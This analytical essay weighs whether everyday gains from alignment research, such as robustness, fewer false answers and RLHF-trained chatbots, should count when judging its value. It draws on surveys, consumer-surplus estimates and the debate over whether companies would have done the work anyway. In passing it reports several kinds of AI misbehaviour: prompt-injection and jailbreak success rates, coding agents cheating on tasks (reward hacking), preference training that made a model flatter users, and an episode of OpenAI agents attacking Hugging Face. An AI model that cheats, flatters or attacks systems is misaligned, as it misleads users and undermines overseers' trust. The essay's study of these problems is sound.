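Gray Swan measures the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that this chance ranges from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company with sensible software controls might let Gemini 4 Argon read its email unattended, but it could hardly let the Nvidia model do so.

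Robustness therefore determines how much a customer can safely let a product do. An assistant that can't safely read outside documents can only use material its owner already trusts, or needs a person to approve each step. A more robust one can read incoming invoices, search the web and act on what it finds, which also encourages companies to deploy AI more widely. Cross cites an IBM estimate that the average security breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million, and describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have leaked data without the user doing anything.

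Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that developers had made progress against prompt injection but that attackers had become more sophisticated, InternetUA reports. So if a company stopped working on robustness, its product would probably become less safe even if the model never changed.

Other robustness work mainly protects people who aren't customers. Gray Swan tests how well models keep refusing to help with chemical and biological weapons when someone tries to get around their safeguards. A single attempt to get around GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards had a 1.4% chance of success for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. The safeguards are less effective against sustained attempts. These refusals don't help an office worker make a better spreadsheet, but the benefit to everyone else could be very large.

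### Alignment research or product engineering

Work on false answers was mostly motivated by improving products. OpenAI introduced its research on hallucination as part of making AI systems "more useful and reliable", and didn't mention catastrophic risk in the announcement. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) records that the fourth, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, had support from the US National Science Foundation and a Simons Investigator award. Any software company might think to reduce false answers by looking facts up and checking answers against each other.

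Safety researchers still helped reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback among the methods that have reduced them, and OpenAI's safety researchers developed that method with future AI in mind. How much of the reduction came from this method is unknown, because products also gained better underlying models and web search over the same years.

Cheating is more closely connected to alignment. Gray Swan classes reward hacking under loss of control, which it counts as a catastrophic risk. Faisal also reports August 2026 research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Someone worried about future AI therefore has reason to study an agent that cheats on a coding task, even if the task hardly matters. A company that sells coding agents wants to stop the same behaviour because its customers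 complain.

The cheating rate of Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The companies may have trained against cheating for safety, for sales or for both, and the published results don't show which. Safety scores may also improve as models become more capable. The gap between developers suggests that ordinary demand for reliable products hadn't been enough to make every company fix the problem by December 2026.

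Robustness work has mixed origins too. Security engineers were protecting software from hostile inputs long before chatbots, and a company that sells an email assistant has to do the same. The UK AI Security Institute brought a public-safety motive and government backing to the 2025 contest. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, so it has both a safety aim and a business interest.

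All this work counts as alignment research if the term covers anything that makes AI reliably do what people intend. A funder who wants to know what research on existential risk has achieved needs a narrower count. Most of the fall in false answers probably doesn't belong in that count. More of the work on cheating belongs there, especially the tests and the research on how cheating spreads to other behaviour. How much of the robustness work belongs depends heavily on whether a safety institute or a product team found and fixed the weakness.

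## The view that users' gains should be counted

The argument for counting the everyday benefits doesn't rely on anything special about AI. It goes like this:

1. Research is good to the extent that it makes people better off.
2. Users gain more from an AI product than they pay for it, and research that makes the product more useful adds to their gain.
3. A payment moves value from the buyer to the seller without reducing the total.
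4. So a benefit still counts in full when a company has charged for it.

Someone who judges research over a short horizon has a particular reason to count users' gains. If existential risk matters mainly because it threatens people alive now, anything else that improves those people's lives matters for the same reason.

On this view, users' gains count even when the market has already rewarded the companies that provided them. Suppose a surgeon charges $4,000 for an operation that restores a patient's sight, which is worth $50,000 to the patient, and the surgeon's time and materials cost $3,000. The patient is $46,000 better off and the surgeon $1,000 better off, for a total gain of $47,000. If the surgeon had charged nothing, the total would still be $47,000. An evaluator who ignored benefits that people pay for, on the grounds that the market had already rewarded the provider, would conclude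 that the free operation did a great deal of good and the identical paid one did none.

As in the earlier example of the AI tool, the payment isn't an extra benefit. *What is generative AI worth?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, states the general principle that well-being changes with the surplus that goods create, not with the money people spend on them.

There is a gap between the first and third steps, because one is about welfare and the other about dollars. A dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If an AI company's shareholders are richer than its customers, a payment from customers to shareholders lowers welfare somewhat, even though the total number of dollars stays the same. This is a reason to give less weight to companies' profits but not to ignore what users gain, and many chatbot users pay nothing.

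Companies' profits from useful AI are also evidence that they might have made it useful without help from safety researchers. That affects how much of the benefit the researchers caused, but not whether users benefited.

### What users say AI is worth to them

The most direct estimate of users' gains comes from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?* In March 2026 they surveyed about 1,900 American adults who had used generative AI, meaning tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content. They offered each person a randomly chosen sum of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500 to give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, and the person answered yes or no.

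The answers measure consumer surplus directly, so there is no need to subtract the price. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for AI tools and would accept no less than $50 a month to give them up. She would also save the $20, so the tools are worth $70 a month to her. Her surplus is $70 minus the $20 price, which is the $50 she asked for.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then fitted a curve, called a logit model, for the probability that a user accepts an offer of p dollars:

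Pr(accept) = 1/(1 + e^(−(α + β ln p)))

This is the same S-shaped function that turns a reward model's scores into probabilities. Fitting sets α and β to match the answers as closely as possible. The median is the offer at which the probability is one half, p = e^(−α/β), or $11.48 a month. Adding up the share of users who would refuse each offer, dollar by dollar from $0 to $500, gives a mean of $124.50 a month.

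The last step is multiplication. Another survey had found that 56% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, or about 115 million people. The total is therefore:

$124.50 × 12 months × 115.3 million users = $172 billion a year

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's update for July 2026 puts the total at $183 billion, up from the $116 billion that the same method gave in July 2025. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the increase since March came from more people using the tools.

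### The mean depends on a few enthusiasts

The mean is almost eleven times the median, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total. Multiplying the median by the number of users gives only about $16 billion a year. In *What AI is actually worth*, the blogger stevenc81 gives this as one of several reasons to think the published total is much too high.

The median is the wrong figure for a total, though. If nine people value a tool at $10 each and one values it at $1,000, they would lose $1,090 in total without it, but multiplying the median by ten gives only $100. The median does better describe the typical user, whose gain is modest.

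But the mean is less solid than it looks. The published mean and median imply that β is about 0.41, and with that value anyone can redo the sum with a different limit on how much a single user's answer may count:

| Most that one user can count for | Mean per month | US total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | about $65 | about $90 billion |
| $500 (the published choice) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
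| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

Without a limit, the sum is infinite, because the share of users who refuse falls too slowly as the offer rises. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their limit conservative, since 12% of respondents refused even $500 and some of them may value AI at far more. That is fair, but it also means the limit largely determines the result. More than two thirds of the mean comes from values between $100 and $500, where the survey tested only three offers. The fitted curve also implies that about 17% of users would refuse $500, but only 12% did, so the curve may be too high in that range.

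Careless answers could also inflate the estimate. If one respondent in a hundred valued AI at almost nothing but refused every offer without thinking, that would add about $5 to the mean and $7 billion to the annual total. Nearly everyone passed the survey's attention check, but it asked them to pick a particular answer, so passing it doesn't show that they thought hard about $500.

### Hypothetical money and real money

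The survey question was hypothetical, so nobody had to give anything up. People often overstate what a thing is worth to them when they answer hypothetical questions about money, but they can also understate it. Collis reports in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* that valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high in experiments with real stakes as in hypothetical ones. Chatbots might be different, so this doesn't justify multiplying the estimate by 3.5, but the hypothetical question alone isn't a reason to assume the true figure is lower.

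At least some regular users will give up AI for real money. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week, or about $173 a month, to stop using AI assistants. Of those assigned to stop for two weeks who finished the study, 81% complied fully. Because the study admitted only people who accepted the price, it can't show how many would have held out for more. (The participants also became less lonely, which raises the separate question of whether people's valuations track their well-being.)

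stevenc81's strongest objection concerns the form of the question. People usually demand much more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Part of the reason is that they dislike losses, and part is that nobody can pay more than they can afford, while anyone can ask for a large sum. Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend their choice on the ground that users already have the tools. But someone who asks how much good an improvement did could reasonably ask what people would have paid to get it, and the answer might be several times smaller.

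Two of stevenc81's other objections are weaker. One is that AI can't be worth $124.50 a month to the average user when most ChatGPT users won't pay $20 for a subscription. But ChatGPT has a free version, and someone who would badly miss it may see little point in buying the better one. Turning down the subscription shows only that the extra features are worth less than $20 to that person.

The other objection is that people who lost ChatGPT could turn to web search, Wikipedia, colleagues or a rival chatbot. The survey asked about losing all AI tools, so rival chatbots wouldn't have been available. Respondents would still have had search engines and colleagues, which a sensible answer already takes into account. The objection does apply to valuing a single product. If Claude disappeared, most of its users could switch to something similar, so the loss would be far less than the value of having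 a chatbot at all.

People can also be wrong about how much AI helps them. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had actually made them 19% slower. The trial was small and today's tools are much better, but the developers' mistake is relevant to any survey that relies on users' own estimates of their gains.

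These problems leave a wide range of possible totals. A total of $16 billion understates what all users gain, unless most of the high valuations are mistakes. The published $183 billion could be several times too high, and could conceivably be too low. Even $16 billion is large compared with what anyone spends on alignment research.

### How much of this is due to alignment research

The survey's estimate of $183 billion a year is for all of generative AI, including the chips, the training text and the years of work on neural networks. It would be wrong to credit alignment research with the whole sum, or to try to divide the sum into shares for each input. A chatbot needs both electricity and training data to be of any use, and if each input got credit for everything that would be lost without it, the credits would add up to many times the total.

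What matters is how much better the products are than they would have been without the research, and Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, provide one of the few measurements of such a difference. They asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary release of Meta's open model Llama. Another was the same model after further training on preferences collected from a varied group of people. A third also adapted to each user's own past preferences. (The fourth received information about the user in its instructions, and did worse than the ordinary release.)

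After each set of conversations, participants stated the most they would pay, between $0 and $10, for a weekly subscription to each version. They bid $0.33 more for the version with extra preference training than for the ordinary one, and $0.43 more for the version that adapted to them. These differences come to about $1.40 to $1.90 a month. If all 115 million American users gained this much, the total would be between $2 billion and $2.6 billion a year.

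This figure is for one extra round of training, since Meta had already trained the ordinary release on people's preferences. The first round probably made a larger difference, as it did when OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. But the bids were hypothetical, and the model was small and old by the standards of 2026. Much of the advantage also came from longer answers. The extra training made the model more inclined to flatter its users, which partly explains their higher ratings, so some of the measured value may not be a real benefit.

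The experiment shows that an alignment technique can be worth orders of magnitude less than AI as a whole and still be worth billions of dollars. Anyone using the $183 billion figure to value a technique has to assume what percentage of it to attribute to that technique, and each percentage point is worth about $1.8 billion a year.

### Who ends up with the value

The history of innovation suggests that companies capture only a small share of the value they create. If they captured nearly all of it, the argument for counting it would still be valid, but it would be mostly about shareholders. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in American business captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that an innovator captures about 7% of the gain in the first year. The extra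 profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as patents expire, competitors copy the idea and better products appear, leaving the innovator with less than 3% after five years.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues round Nordhaus's result to about 3%. If innovators keep 2.2% of the gains, everyone else gets about $44 for each dollar they keep. This figure is an average. Drug companies with strong patents keep much more, while the public gets almost all of the gains from better weather forecasting because the knowledge is free to use.

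Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return on investment and risk, whereas some comparisons set users' surplus against AI companies' total revenue. Collis, for example, compares $97 billion of surplus in the United States in 2024 with about $7 billion of revenue and concludes that consumers got about 93% of the gains. But most of a company's revenue pays for chips, electricity and staff. Counting all of it as gain overstates what the company keeps, and could make a business that loses money appear to capture value.

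These comparisons also go out of date quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion with $14.2 billion of worldwide revenue, a forecast from July 2025. OpenAI alone took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, 2026) adds that about half came from businesses and half from consumers, and that Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion.

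| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | At an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from consumers | about $5 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI, from businesses | about $5 billion | about $20 billion |
| Anthropic, from all customers | about $17 billion | about $68 billion |

The two companies' figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share for some of these sales.

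The survey asked individuals about their own use and leaves out most of what businesses gain from the AI they buy, so the last column's total of $108 billion doesn't show that companies now take more than a third of the value. A fairer comparison is between the $183 billion surplus and the $20 billion a year that OpenAI gets from consumers. OpenAI's figure is about a ninth of the surplus, even though it covers the whole world and the surplus covers only the United States. If the median is the better guide to surplus, however, consumers gain only $16 billion beyond the price, which is less than they pay OpenAI, and the claim that users get nearly all the value no longer holds.

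### Investors are paying for some of it

OpenAI sells its products for much less than it spends. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, when it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. The loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

If payments between buyers and sellers are transfers, investors' losses must be counted too. Suppose the AI tool from earlier, worth $30 a month to a user who pays $20, costs $25 a month to supply. The user gains $10 and the investors lose $5, so the world is better off by $5. Counting only the user's $10 would make the benefit look twice as large as it is.

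OpenAI's loss comes to about $44 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. Part of that goes to research and future models rather than to subsidizing current users. Investors expect to get the money back, and OpenAI is raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Subtracting the full $44 billion from $183 billion would still leave a large gain, but subtracting it from $16 billion would leave a loss. The second comparison would be unfair to OpenAI, because its spending also serves businesses and people outside the United States.

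The losses weaken the case for alignment research less than they weaken the case for AI products in general. If research raises the tool's value from $30 to $34 and the cost of supply stays at $25, the total gain rises by $4, from $5 to $9, whether or not the company makes a profit. The training that produced InstructGPT was a cheap improvement of this kind.

A more useful product can also attract new users, and the losses matter more in their case. If a new user values a free chatbot at $3 a month and it costs $5 a month to serve him, his arrival makes the world $2 a month worse off. An estimate that multiplies the average gain by the number of users would leave out this loss.

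### What businesses gain

Businesses are users too, and some of the best evidence of their gains comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer support agents at a large business software firm that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant, built on GPT-3, read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet, while allowing for differences between agents and between months.

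With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour. Less skilled agents improved by 30%, while the best ones became slightly faster but gave slightly worse help. Customer satisfaction hardly changed, and customers were more polite. At that rate, 87 agents can do the work of 100. The firm might keep the saving, pass it on in lower prices or share it with staff, whose bonuses depended partly on how many chats they handled. The study had no data on wages, so it doesn't show how the saving was divided. If the firm cut jobs in response, the losses of the people who had held them should be counted too.

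The assistant's developer had trained it to favour empathetic replies, point to the right technical documents and avoid unprofessional language, using a method that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond call "similar in spirit" to InstructGPT's training. This connects preference-based training to a measured gain in an ordinary workplace, but only loosely, because the developer also trained the assistant on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the firm's best agents, and nobody tested a version without the preference training. Most agents got the assistant in late 2020 and early 2021, before OpenAI published its InstructGPT paper. The developer may have learned from OpenAI's earlier papers or arrived at something similar independently.

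Other trials also find gains, though results vary considerably. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found that support agents with an AI assistant responded faster and moved conversations along sooner, even later in a chat when the assistant was no longer available. Rinehart's review covers three trials in which software developers with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and one in which law students' productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of six kinds of legal work. In another trial, people who used AI for a management problem beyond the AI's abilities were 19% less likely to get the right answer.

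Rinehart concludes that gains on single tasks are often large but effects on whole firms are smaller, because firms have to reorganise their work before faster tasks raise output. Multiplying a 15% or 26% gain by a country's wage bill would therefore exaggerate what businesses have gained so far. Adding business gains to the consumer surplus can also count some benefits twice, because almost half the people in the consumer survey used AI for work, and some of them will have thought of their jobs when they turned down the money.

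The trials also suggest where reliability is worth most. A support agent can discard a bad suggestion in a second, so errors do little harm. An employee who trusts a wrong answer to a management problem can lose more than the tool has saved. Alignment research that makes a model flag questions it can't answer reliably would be worth much more in the second case, but average productivity figures don't separate the two.

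### Methods that other companies can use

The companies that pay for alignment research don't collect all of its benefits, partly because they publish so much of the research. After OpenAI published its papers on preference training, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta used the technique too. Kirk and colleagues took Llama and improved it further with Direct Preference Optimization, a published method that anyone may use. None of these uses adds to OpenAI's revenue, so a calculation based on OpenAI's sales would leave out their benefits.

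Publication increases the benefit by spreading it to more users, and it also gives users a larger share. In the earlier example, the company kept $3 of a $4 improvement by raising its price, which it could do only while competitors had nothing as good. Once they can copy the improvement, some will undercut the higher price, and most of the $4 will go to the user. OpenAI has been cutting prices while it competes with Anthropic for business customers. Nordhaus's 20% annual decline refers to this process, which is probably faster for a published training method than for a patented drug.

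Companies can still keep some of the advantage, because a paper that explains how to fit a reward model usually leaves out the customer data, the raters' choices and the many small decisions that make the method work well. Even so, published alignment methods are more like weather forecasting than drugs, and much of their everyday value probably goes to people who have never paid the company that developed them. Estimates based on one company's products therefore tend to be too low, unless its rivals would soon have developed the same methods themselves.

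## The view that companies would have done the work anyway

Research benefits users only if it gives them something they wouldn't otherwise have had. A company that sells chatbots has its own reasons to make them helpful, so its engineers might have built something like InstructGPT even if no safety researcher had worked there. People who discount the everyday benefits accept that users gain a lot from better products, but they doubt that alignment research deserves much of the credit.

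### The equilibrium argument

Simon Skade, who did alignment research from 2022 to 2025, makes this case in *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026). A company can spend its next dollar on safety or on making its AI more capable. Safety work helps its brand and prevents harms that could lead to lawsuits or regulation, so the company funds safety until another dollar spent on it would earn no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. If a charity then pays for safety research that the company would have funded, the company can spend its own money on something else.

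Suppose a company has $1 billion for research, and its most profitable split is always 10% for safety and 90% for capabilities. A charity gives it $10 million worth of safety research of a kind the company would have paid for. The company now has $1.01 billion of research to divide, so it wants $101 million of safety research and spends only $91 million of its own money on it.

| Charity's gift of safety research | Company's spending on safety | Total safety research | Company's spending on capabilities |
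|---|---|---|---|
| none | $100 million | $100 million | $900 million |
| $10 million | $91 million | $101 million | $909 million |
| $200 million | none | $200 million | $1,000 million |

The $10 million gift adds $1 million to safety and $9 million to capabilities. A charity can do better by giving more than the company would have wanted, but half of the $200 million still goes to capabilities.

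Skade applies the same reasoning to hiring. If a talented researcher takes a safety job that the company would have filled anyway, and an equally good replacement would have cost more, the company saves money, which it will probably use to "race faster". Published research can save money for every company that uses it. Skade thinks this harm is small, because AI companies' safety budgets are small.

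The charity's money may still benefit customers. The company puts the $9 million into capabilities because it expects to earn as much there as it would have from safety, and it earns money partly by making products people want. But the grant is then little better than a gift to the company, which few charities would choose to make.

Skade makes several exceptions. The argument applies much less to research that helps prevent an existential catastrophe but has little commercial use, such as ambitious approaches to alignment that may work only on later systems. It also doesn't apply to research on how countries could verify an AI treaty. Within companies, people who care about existential risk may do a job better than their replacements would, especially if the replacements would hide a problem instead of fixing it. Some companies may spend more on safety than is profitable. Anyone who trusts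 a particular company to act for the good of humanity can also count saving that company money as a benefit.

Skade adds that until recently, companies had little commercial reason to fund work relevant to existential risk, so the argument is weaker for older research. The incentive grew after July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and AI companies saw how much trouble a misbehaving model could cause them.

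OpenAI's response fits the argument fairly well, because no charity had to pay for it. Experts estimated that the computation for investigating the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). New safeguards, including more use of AI models to monitor other models, add an average of 20% to the computation needed for parts of training. The company is also putting more computation into understanding how its systems reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

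OpenAI says the measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites, as a reason for urgency, early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. But a company that expects its next model to be dangerous also has a commercial reason to spend more on safety.

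### Where the argument can fail

The argument assumes that a company would have paid for the research, which is less likely when rivals can use the results. Suppose a study costs $10 million and would be worth $4 million to each of five AI companies. Together they would gain $20 million, but none would pay for the study alone. A charity that pays for it isn't replacing any company's spending, and the companies' customers may benefit too.

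The argument also assumes that companies know which research would be profitable. In Gray Swan's tests, one of Google's models cheated far more often than any of OpenAI's best models. These companies compete for some of the same customers, so it would be surprising if both were already spending the most profitable amount on preventing cheating. At least one has probably misjudged what customers want or how to provide it.

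Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies increasingly do their own work on making models safe and secure. This makes it more likely that a company would have done any given piece of commercially useful work anyway. But some of the people who do this safety work joined these companies because they were worried about existential risk, so a company's safety work doesn't reliably show what it would have done without them.

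### Would somebody else have developed RLHF?

RLHF is a good test of this view because safety researchers developed it before companies were making much money from language models. Christiano argued in 2023 that RLHF was becoming more important commercially, but that this also made it more certain that somebody would have developed it. He also thought that training models to imitate good answers (imitation learning) worked nearly as well.

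Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's essay. He pointed out that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF training before ChatGPT came out. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Habryka put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was well over two years, from mid-2020 to November 2022, which makes his point somewhat stronger.

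Habryka also recalled Christiano saying earlier that RLHF was unlikely to have a large commercial effect, because otherwise more people interested in capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka warned that he might be misremembering, but the reasoning is close to Skade's. If companies always found the most profitable research, the lack of RLHF teams elsewhere would suggest that RLHF had little commercial value. Its later success suggests that companies can overlook a valuable method for years.

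Christiano replied that his team had worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and that others would have done it once it did. He thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected that he would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka wasn't convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

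The customer support assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied is some evidence for Christiano's view. Its developer wanted to sell a better assistant and used a method like InstructGPT's before OpenAI published InstructGPT, so the commercial incentive was already leading at least one company to do this kind of work. The evidence is weaker if the developer learned from OpenAI's earlier papers.

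### What the early chatbots showed

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about how much users would have lost with the next best method. Two OpenAI models from 2022 allow a comparison of the methods. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, including its own models' answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement.

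This comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data, so reinforcement learning might not explain the whole difference. And text-davinci-002 had already benefited from people's judgements, because it learned to imitate answers that reviewers had chosen. The comparison therefore gives some evidence about the value of reinforcement learning but little about the value of collecting human preferences.

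Readers of Christiano's essay also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from its free and convenient chat interface. One commenter thought a journalist or investor would have been about as impressed by a chatbot made with imitation and carefully written prompts. Another had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive and noticed a clear improvement on the day ChatGPT came out. A third thought the biggest change was ChatGPT's ability to keep track of longer conversations, which probably had nothing to do with RLHF. These are individual impressions, but they show that several things changed at about the same time.

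In February 2023 Habryka thought he had found better evidence in Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known to some users as Sydney, which had become notorious for hostile replies. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, the chatbot showed what companies could build with the next best method, and that the result was "economically unviable".

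Other commenters suggested different explanations. One was that Microsoft had trained Bing's chatbot badly, since it often repeated itself while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't, even though neither of those had been trained with RLHF. Another was that Bing could search the web, where some users were planting text for it to find. Habryka accepted that poor training data was a plausible explanation, but offered to bet that more imitation learning alone would leave Bing with much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

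Both sides could be partly right if RLHF improves typical answers only modestly but does much more to prevent very bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care most about the very bad answers, since a single threatening reply can end up in the newspapers. A win rate wouldn't show the benefit of preventing them, because a model that gives a terrible answer once in a thousand requests can still win most comparisons. If RLHF made companies willing to release chatbots to the public, it was worth more to users than the modest improvement in typical answers suggests.

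### Why doing it sooner matters

Even so, companies would probably have adopted RLHF eventually, because the method is fairly simple and the commercial reward for improving chatbots was enormous after ChatGPT. Christiano thought that if companies hadn't adopted it, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. In that case, users would have had products of similar quality.

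One reader argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or was harmful, because it advanced capabilities. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". He pointed out that, by the reader's reasoning, the people who first built larger language models also made no difference, because somebody else would have done it eventually. He thinks most work in science and engineering has its effect mainly by making things happen sooner.

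This is a good reply to the claim that the everyday benefits are zero, but it also limits how large they can be. If safety researchers made chatbots more helpful a year earlier than companies would have, they deserve credit for about a year of the improvement rather than for every year since. A year of improvement can still be a large benefit when millions of people use the product.

Christiano also hoped that developing RLHF early would let researchers start sooner on harder alignment problems. He later admitted that this had gone less well than he expected, because most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on GPT-3 and needed more capable models. He had expected some of them to give interesting results on a fairly small version of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He considers this the best argument that his early work had little impact, since the team could have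 worked on something else while waiting for others to develop RLHF. The early start may therefore have helped users more than it helped research on the harder problems that motivated it.

### Which improvements come with general ability

Companies may also get some improvements without doing any safety research, because more capable models are better at many things. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills into one score for general ability. This score, the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ, accounts for about 71% of the variation in their results.

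They then ranked the models by general ability and by their scores on various safety tests, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, 0% means there is no consistent relationship, and −100% means the order is reversed. On every safety test, a higher score means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe.

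| What the safety test measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving helpful answers in conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Winning people's votes against other chatbots (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy (calibration error) | 20.1% |
| Resisting tricks that people wrote to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
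| Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the answer that the user prefers (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

For calibration, the comparison is with accuracy on a single test of knowledge. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test that correlates this strongly with ability may measure much the same thing. Ren and colleagues conclude that this is true of around half of the safety tests they studied. They warn that companies can present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

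The choice of calibration measure can matter a great deal. The Brier score, another common measure, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it rewards correct answers as well as appropriate confidence. By that measure, more capable models seem much better calibrated. The calibration error in the table isolates the match between confidence and accuracy, and it improves little with capability. This suggests that a more capable chatbot will make fewer mistakes but may still be overconfident about the ones it makes.

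These results support a large but not complete discount for improvements in helpfulness and accuracy, because a company that simply built a better model would probably have got some of them. InstructGPT's raters preferred a small preference-trained model to one more than a hundred times larger, so good training can provide improvements that a company would otherwise have had to wait for. All the models in the table were also chat models already trained to be useful, and the developers with the largest computing budgets may have done this training best. For models without that training, the correlation for helpful conversation was lower, at 64.2%.

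A low or negative correlation doesn't show that companies would ignore a problem, either. They can invest in an improvement that doesn't come automatically with ability if doing so is profitable. In 2024 more capable models were no better at resisting tricks, but by late 2026 several companies had used special training and safeguards to make their models much harder to attack, partly because their customers needed the protection.

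Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain as models become more capable. Skade advises funders to favour work that companies wouldn't pay for. Both recommendations lead away from the research that benefits customers most. If customers badly want an improvement, a company will probably pay for it before long, so the discount should be greatest where customers benefit most, although many everyday benefits go to people who aren't customers.

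### Harm to people who aren't customers

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues the goals of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, and socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. A system can be perfectly aligned with its operator and still harm other people.

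In one of their examples, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep users engaged. It succeeds but also increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed, this is a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal and it did something he didn't want. If he finds out and carries on anyway, it is a failure of social alignment. The harm is the same in both cases, but Mark has a reason to pay for a solution only in the first.

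Korinek and Balwit add that an operator may not know that its AI harms others and may have little incentive to find out. They suggest impact assessments for AI, like those governments require before a motorway or an oil pipeline is built. Taxing harmful uses or letting victims sue could also make operators take account of the harm they cause. Companies may also invest too little in making AI tools for scientific research reliable, because such tools may benefit society much more than they benefit their developers.

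The invented court citations that Voss describes are a real example of harm to others, because they waste the time of judges and opposing lawyers. Sanctions give lawyers a reason to check citations and look for a product that invents fewer of them. Without such penalties, much of the benefit of a more accurate product would go to people who don't pay the developer.

Skade's argument is weaker for improvements like these, and for refusals to help with weapons, because companies have less reason to provide them. They still have some incentives, including the risk of lawsuits and regulation and the consciences of their staff. The further these incentives fall short of reflecting the full harm, the more of the credit for preventing it belongs to outside research.

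### Reliability that buyers can't see

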